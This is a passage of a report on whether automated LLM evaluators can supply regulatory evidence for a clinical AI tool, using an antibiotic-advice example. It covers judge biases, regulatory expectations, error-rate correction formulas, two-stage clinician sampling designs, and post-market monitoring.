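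The judges also favoured text written by a model. The experts preferred the doctor's summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The LLM judge preferred the model's summary in 33.7%. The model that had written the summaries showed less of this bias than some of the others, so models recognising their own work does not fully explain it. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, judges from three model families, GPT, Gemini and Llama, also all favoured replies to patients that GPT-4 had drafted. Choosing an evaluator from a different company may therefore reduce the bias without removing it.

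When Pakull and colleagues gave the judges detailed rules for each criterion, the judges' ratings moved further from the experts'. Examples of good ratings helped most of the judges, but when the task was to find errors, the same kind of examples raised one model's detection rate by 16.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 14.8. A prompt that works for one task may therefore not work for another.

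In Feng and colleagues' study, LLM judges agreed with physicians most on completeness, partly because both tended to prefer the longer answer. A developer could therefore raise its system's score by adding text, even if this made the dose harder to find.

The most serious problem is that the evaluator and the device can make the same mistakes. Suppose the antibiotic tool and its evaluator both use a foundation model that learned an outdated dose. The tool will recommend that dose, the evaluator will accept it, and the score will be perfect. Comparing the evaluator with clinicians may not reveal the error either, if the sample they review includes few cases involving that drug. The MHRA raised this concern about circularity after the Philips trial. Most of the 49 studies in the review didn't look for such problems. Of these studies, 36 did no bias testing, and 27 used only GPT models as judges.

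Giving the evaluator an independent source reduces the risk. VeriFact used the same Llama model to write and check summaries, but checked each claim against the patient's record instead of relying on what the model had learned. An evaluator of the antibiotic tool could similarly use the current prescribing information.

### Clinicians disagree too

One reply to these criticisms is that clinicians are an unreliable standard. The physicians in the HealthBench data split on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite evidence that pathologists agreed with the reference diagnosis on 75.3% of breast biopsies, but on only 48% of borderline ones. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians rating the same summaries gave identical scores only 26% to 47% of the time.

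It would be unreasonable to require an automated evaluator to agree with clinicians 95% of the time on a question where two specialists agree 75% of the time. Even so, matching the specialists' rate of agreement doesn't make the software equivalent to a doctor. If two doctors each miss a different tenth of the errors, one will catch most of what the other missed. But if an evaluator always overlooks doses that are too high for patients with failing kidneys, neither running it again nor testing it on ten thousand more replies will help.

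Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed far more often about borderline replies than about clearly good or clearly bad ones. Differences in strictness between doctors explained very little of the variation in their verdicts. So an automated evaluator's disagreement with one doctor on a borderline reply may not be an error, but disagreement with a unanimous panel probably is.

Pakull and colleagues report that their automated judges diverged most from the experts on texts where all the experts gave the same score. This is partly because their measure compares the whole spread of ratings and is stricter when the experts are unanimous. By a simpler measure, average distance from the experts' median, the judges were slightly closer to the experts on these texts than on the others.

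Some of the disagreement among doctors is avoidable. In the HealthBench data, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. If a test question for the antibiotic tool doesn't mention the patient's kidney function, one specialist may assume it is normal and accept a dose that another rejects. Adding the laboratory result would give both specialists and the software the same information.

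## What would make an automated evaluator's scores acceptable as evidence?

An automated evaluator can be useful without matching clinicians perfectly, but a company submitting its scores to a regulator needs to know what would make them credible. No authority in the United States, the European Union or Great Britain has ruled on this, and the FDA has only published ideas for comment. Binding rules on quality systems cover measuring tools in general, but applying them to a language model that grades text requires interpretation. The requirements below are this report's analysis of those rules, not official policy.

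### What the FDA wrote and what consultants added

The FDA's 2026 discussion paper describes adjudicators who are independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. Innolitics quotes the agency as adding that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

Innolitics concludes that an LLM judge is "admissible" if it is independent and qualified, and that the maker must validate it against a human-adjudicated sample. The FDA's sentence on LLM adjudicators covers only independence. That condition doesn't commit the FDA to accepting them, and the agency says the paper doesn't communicate its expectations about evidence. Validation against clinicians is a sensible condition, but here it is an inference by Innolitics, a consultancy that device companies can hire to build LLM judges.

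The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring after a device goes on sale. If so, it wants to know how to evaluate the agents, according to WSGR. It has not proposed an answer.

Independence is harder to define for a model than for a doctor. If the antibiotic tool uses a foundation model from one company, an evaluator that uses the same company's model would seem to fail the FDA's condition. A rival's model would pass, although it might make the same mistakes. Even a device maker that doesn't own the evaluator's model can influence the result by trying several evaluators and keeping the one that gives the best score. It could avoid this by committing to one evaluator before the test or by having an outside organisation choose and run it. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could act as adjudicators.

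The FDA may first decide whether to accept an automated evaluator's scores in a single application rather than in guidance. Covington notes that predetermined change control plans emerged as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them and the FDA issued guidance. Companies can also ask FDA staff for feedback before applying. In October 2024, Innolitics asked them whether an LLM other than the device's own model could adjudicate a secondary test set.

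### Treating the evaluator as a measuring instrument

A maker that uses an automated evaluator to show that its device works is using the evaluator as measuring equipment. ISO 13485, which US regulation makes binding on most device makers, requires the maker to validate software used in its quality system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, in proportion to the risk. The maker must also calibrate or verify measuring equipment where valid results depend on it and, if the equipment turns out to be faulty, assess whether earlier results still hold.

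The standard does not mention language models. It is voluntary in the EU, but manufacturers commonly use it to show that their quality systems meet the MDR. The FDA's final guidance on computer software assurance, issued in September 2025, is also not binding. It recommends more rigorous testing for quality-system software whose failure could foreseeably make a device less safe. That seems to include an evaluator used to determine whether a device passes its safety test.

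For the antibiotic tool, the maker would first state the evaluator's own intended use in terms that someone can test, such as "detects wrong doses and missed allergies in English-language antibiotic advice for adults" rather than "assesses clinical quality". The reference standard would be the verdicts of infection specialists who grade the same replies without seeing the evaluator's scores.

An automated evaluator would have to be validated on the same kind of text it will score. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study outside medicine, found that a simple correction for each metric worked well on retail calls but that calibration depended on the domain. The judges' scores differed most from people's on safety. Even within one subject, an evaluator may score some qualities well and others poorly. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites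 research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. An evaluator validated on discharge summaries would therefore need to be validated again for antibiotic advice.

The maker would also have to fix the judge's version, including the model, its instructions, its settings, any reference documents and the threshold for flagging a reply. This may be difficult, because a judge can go out of date within months, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes. That paper, which tested a dental hygiene coach, therefore recommends a reusable procedure rather than a particular judge. Before asking experts to review anything, developers check that a candidate's scores are usable, are consistent with other judges' scores and don't detectably favour the candidate's own model family. These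 checks can rule out a bad judge without expert review, but they cannot show that the remaining judges are right.

The evaluator would need revalidation after any change to it and after some changes to the device. If an update made the antibiotic tool's replies longer and more confident, an unchanged evaluator might miss more of their errors.

The FDA has a voluntary scheme, described in final guidance, for qualifying medical device development tools. Once the agency qualifies a tool for a defined context of use, any device maker can rely on it in that context without proving its suitability again. In 2024, the FDA qualified an Apple Watch feature as a secondary measure in studies of certain heart devices. The feature estimates how much of the time a person has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. An evaluator that detects dose errors could in principle follow the same route. WSGR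 stresses that the FDA cites the scheme only as a possible analogue and doesn't suggest that it covers generative AI testing now. Qualification would be easier for a model that its developer can store unchanged than for one that a supplier runs over the internet and may retire.

### Correcting the error rate

If clinicians have measured the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity, the maker can correct its raw count. Here sensitivity (Se) is the share of faulty outputs that the evaluator flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of sound outputs that it passes. If the true error rate is p, the evaluator flags this share of all outputs:

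f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (f + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of the antibiotic tool's replies. The true error rate is then:

(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 2.6%

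Of 10,000 replies, about 260 are faulty, and the evaluator flags 208 of them. It also flags 292 sound replies, so more than half of its 500 flags are false alarms.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the specificity. If clinicians measured the specificity on 300 sound replies, its 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way. At a specificity of 95%, false alarms could account for almost all the flags and the true error rate would be close to zero, while at 99% the true error rate would be about 5%. A maker that had to show an error rate below 3% could not tell from this result whether the tool had passed.

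*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes all the sources of uncertainty. (The paper defines sensitivity by correct answers, so its sensitivity is our specificity, and vice versa.) If the evaluator scored 10,000 replies and clinicians measured its sensitivity on 50 faulty ones, the interval runs from 0 to 4.9%. About 94% of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so running the evaluator on another 100,000 replies would barely narrow the interval.

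It might also be better to leave the evaluator out. To estimate an error rate of 2.6% to within half a percentage point, clinicians could read about 3,900 random replies and count the errors. To get the same precision from the correction formula, they would have to read about 8,400 to measure the evaluator well enough. Lee and colleagues found that the correction compares best with human review when about half the answers are wrong, which is far above the 2.6% in this example. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a general benchmark of people's preferences, beat human review alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did beat human review alone.

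### Combining automated scores with clinicians' reviews

Kim proposes a two-stage design that makes better use of the same clinicians. The evaluator scores every output, and the clinicians grade a random sample. The goal is still to estimate the clinicians' verdicts, and the automated scores only make that estimate more precise.

For example, an evaluator scores 10,000 replies and flags 500. Clinicians read a random 1,000, which happen to include 60 flagged replies instead of the expected 50. They find 25 errors among those 60 and five among the other 940. A simple count gives an error rate of 3.0%, but the sample contains too many suspicious replies. Weighting the two groups by their true shares corrects for this:

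0.05 × (25 ÷ 60) + 0.95 × (5 ÷ 940) ≈ 2.6%

The estimate stays valid even if the evaluator is poor, because the investigators know each reply's chance of selection. A poor evaluator just saves less work. Kim's formula gives the number of outputs that clinicians must read:

n = N × (1 − R²) ÷ (N ÷ n* − R²)

N is the number of outputs the evaluator scores, and n* is the number clinicians would have to read without it. R² is the share of variation in clinicians' ratings that the automated scores predict. In Kim's example, a study needs the precision of 200 clinician reviews and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 automated scores, clinicians need to read only 65 outputs. If they can read 100, 400 automated scores are enough.

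Investigators have to estimate R² from a pilot study, and the estimate could be wrong. If the true R² were 0.4, those 65 reviews and 2,000 scores would give the precision of about 106 clinician reviews, not 200. Kim suggests planning with a cautiously low estimate of R². The design also depends on clinicians' ratings being a sound standard, and so far it covers only one rater and single replies, not conversations.

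The antibiotic evaluator has a specificity of 97%, but its R² is only about 0.32 because errors are rare and most flags are false alarms. The table shows how many replies clinicians would have to read to estimate the 2.6% error rate to within half a percentage point. In the two-stage designs, the evaluator scores 39,000 replies.

| Design | Replies clinicians read |
|---|---:|
| Correction formula | 8,400 |
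| Clinicians alone | 3,900 |
| Two-stage, with a simple random sample | 2,750 |
| Two-stage, reading flagged replies more often | 1,400 |

In the last design, clinicians read random samples of about 370 flagged replies and 1,050 unflagged ones, and the investigators weight the results to reflect how each group was sampled. This greatly reduces the reading, but the clinicians would probably find only about six errors among the unflagged replies, so the margin of half a point is approximate.

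Kim also recommends sending clinicians more of the outputs whose ratings the evaluator predicts poorly. Clinicians might check a few replies to confirm that the evaluator extracts drug names correctly, and many more to see whether it can judge the choice of drug. Even when R² was 0.8 for one kind of output and 0.1 for another, this reduced the number of reviews by at most 12.9% compared with sampling both at the same rate.

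### Four uses and the evidence each would need

An evaluator good enough to help an engineer may not be good enough to use in deciding whether a device goes on sale. No authority has set the requirements in this table, which are based on what would happen if the evaluator were wrong.

| Use | What the scores decide | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Development testing | Which version the engineers keep | The evaluator ranks versions roughly as clinicians do |
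| Screening | Which replies clinicians read | High sensitivity to serious errors; random checks of unflagged replies |
| Premarket endpoint | Whether the device passes | An independent evaluator, fixed in advance; a clinician-reviewed sample from the same test |
| Continuous monitoring | Whether someone investigates | Stable sensitivity and specificity; regular clinician review; planted errors |

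#### Development testing

During development, engineers may try dozens of versions of a tool in a week, far more than clinicians could review. Automated scoring is routine at this stage. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* cites a survey in which 92% of teams ran LLM judges in their release pipelines. A wrong score does limited harm if a proper test follows.

Raw scores can understate an improvement. If a new version cut the antibiotic tool's error rate from 4% to 2%, the share of replies the evaluator flags would fall only from 6.1% to 4.5%.

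An automated evaluator's scores can also suggest progress that isn't there. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. This is probably because such a judge has little random error, so even a slight preference for longer replies, for example, can look statistically significant. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, the researchers used several judges, a held-out validation set and two human raters, and would still have published a false finding. Arawjo recommends correcting the scores with a sample that people have labelled. As a rule of thumb, a judge is worth using for this if its squared correlation with people's ratings is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below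 0.2. By that standard, the antibiotic evaluator is borderline.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models how the gap between human and automated ratings depends on measurable features. Adjusting for these features brought the scores of six automated judges closer to human ratings on two general benchmarks. The method can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure.

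The more often engineers use an automated evaluator's scores to choose between versions of a product, the more they fit the product to the evaluator's faults. The manufacturer should therefore use evidence other than that evaluator's scores for the final test.

#### Screening for human review

The case for using an automated evaluator is strongest in screening, where it selects replies for clinicians to review. Suppose one in 1,000 of the antibiotic tool's replies contains a serious error, and the evaluator flags 80% of these and 3% of the other replies. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag about 308, including eight of the ten with serious errors. Clinicians who read 308 replies chosen at random would probably find no serious errors.

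*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) suggests using several weighted metrics, grading errors by their severity in context, and calling in a person when evaluators disagree about a critical judgement. For the antibiotic tool, a disagreement about the dose might trigger a review, while one about tone would not.

This works badly if all the evaluators share a blind spot. An evaluator's confidence isn't a reliable trigger either, because Feng and colleagues found that LLM judges were generally overconfident and reported more extreme differences between answers than physicians did. Clinicians also have to stay alert through 300 false alarms to find eight real errors. Nobody will find the other two unless clinicians also read some of the replies the evaluator passed.

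A company could let the evaluator block suspicious replies before a doctor sees them. The evaluator would then affect care directly, and it would make sense to validate it as part of the device.

#### Premarket endpoint

Innolitics argues that clinicians could annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and train a large language model (LLM) to judge the rest. It also suggests that a study's main result could be an error rate measured by an LLM, with people adjudicating a subsample. Cheaper evidence might let small companies run larger tests and cover more kinds of patients.

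Automated scores add more precision when R² is higher. With the antibiotic evaluator, 1,000 clinician reviews and 10,000 automated scores would give about the same precision as 1,400 clinician reviews. If R² were 0.8, as it might be for a simple question such as which drug is named in the reply, the same combination would match about 3,600 clinician reviews. For serious errors that occur once in 1,000 replies, R² falls to about 0.02, and the automated scores add almost nothing unless clinicians deliberately read more of the flagged replies.

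The 1,000 reports that trained the judge also cannot be used to measure its performance, for the same reason that a device maker must keep its training and test data separate. To measure it, clinicians would have to grade a new random sample from the test itself.

Kim accepts that automated ratings might replace human ones where the question is well defined and mistakes do little harm, but not in safety assessment, where experts' ratings remain the standard. Current evidence suggests that a manufacturer would be safer using automated scores to refine a result based on clinicians' ratings than submitting automated scores alone.

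#### Continuous monitoring

An automated evaluator could continuously score every reply. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) says this might reveal drift more readily than occasional planned reviews. Li and colleagues see routine monitoring as one of the main benefits of LLM judges.

In the earlier monitoring example, clinicians who read 200 replies a week took 3.6 weeks on average to notice that the error rate had doubled from 2% to 4%. At 50,000 questions a year, the evaluator could score every reply, or about 960 a week. With an alarm at 61 flags, it would raise a false alarm about once every three years and catch the doubling in about 2.6 weeks. Clinicians would need to read replies only after an alarm or as a routine check on the evaluator.

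The correction formula is more useful here than in a premarket test, because the maker can measure the evaluator once and use the result for some time. Suppose the true error rate rises from 2.6% to 5.2%, and the evaluator flags 7% of replies instead of 5%. The formula gives the correct 5.2%. If the maker assumed that errors were still as common among flagged replies, and among unflagged ones, as before, it would estimate only 3.4%. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the error rate changes, as long as the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity don't.

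A supplier's update could introduce a type of error that the evaluator never catches. The number of flags would not rise, and the corrected rate would stay at 2.6% despite the new errors. Clinicians would therefore still have to read a random sample of replies, including unflagged ones.

The same applies to the supervisory agents in the FDA's question. Reviewers could test an agent by planting known errors among the replies it monitors, then measuring how many it flags and how quickly. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so reviewers would also need to check replies that the agent had passed.

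In its 2024 submission to the FDA, Innolitics proposed that engineers and radiologists audit the LLM grader, with acceptance rates above 95%, and that a second model check the grader. The audit is a good idea, but the 95% threshold is weak because a grader that approved every reply would meet it if errors were rare. The target should be the share of serious errors that the grader catches.

An agent might also be able to act, for example by switching the antibiotic tool off when errors rise. The maker would then have to consider what happens if the agent wrongly switches it off at night, when the junior doctor on duty has no specialist to ask.
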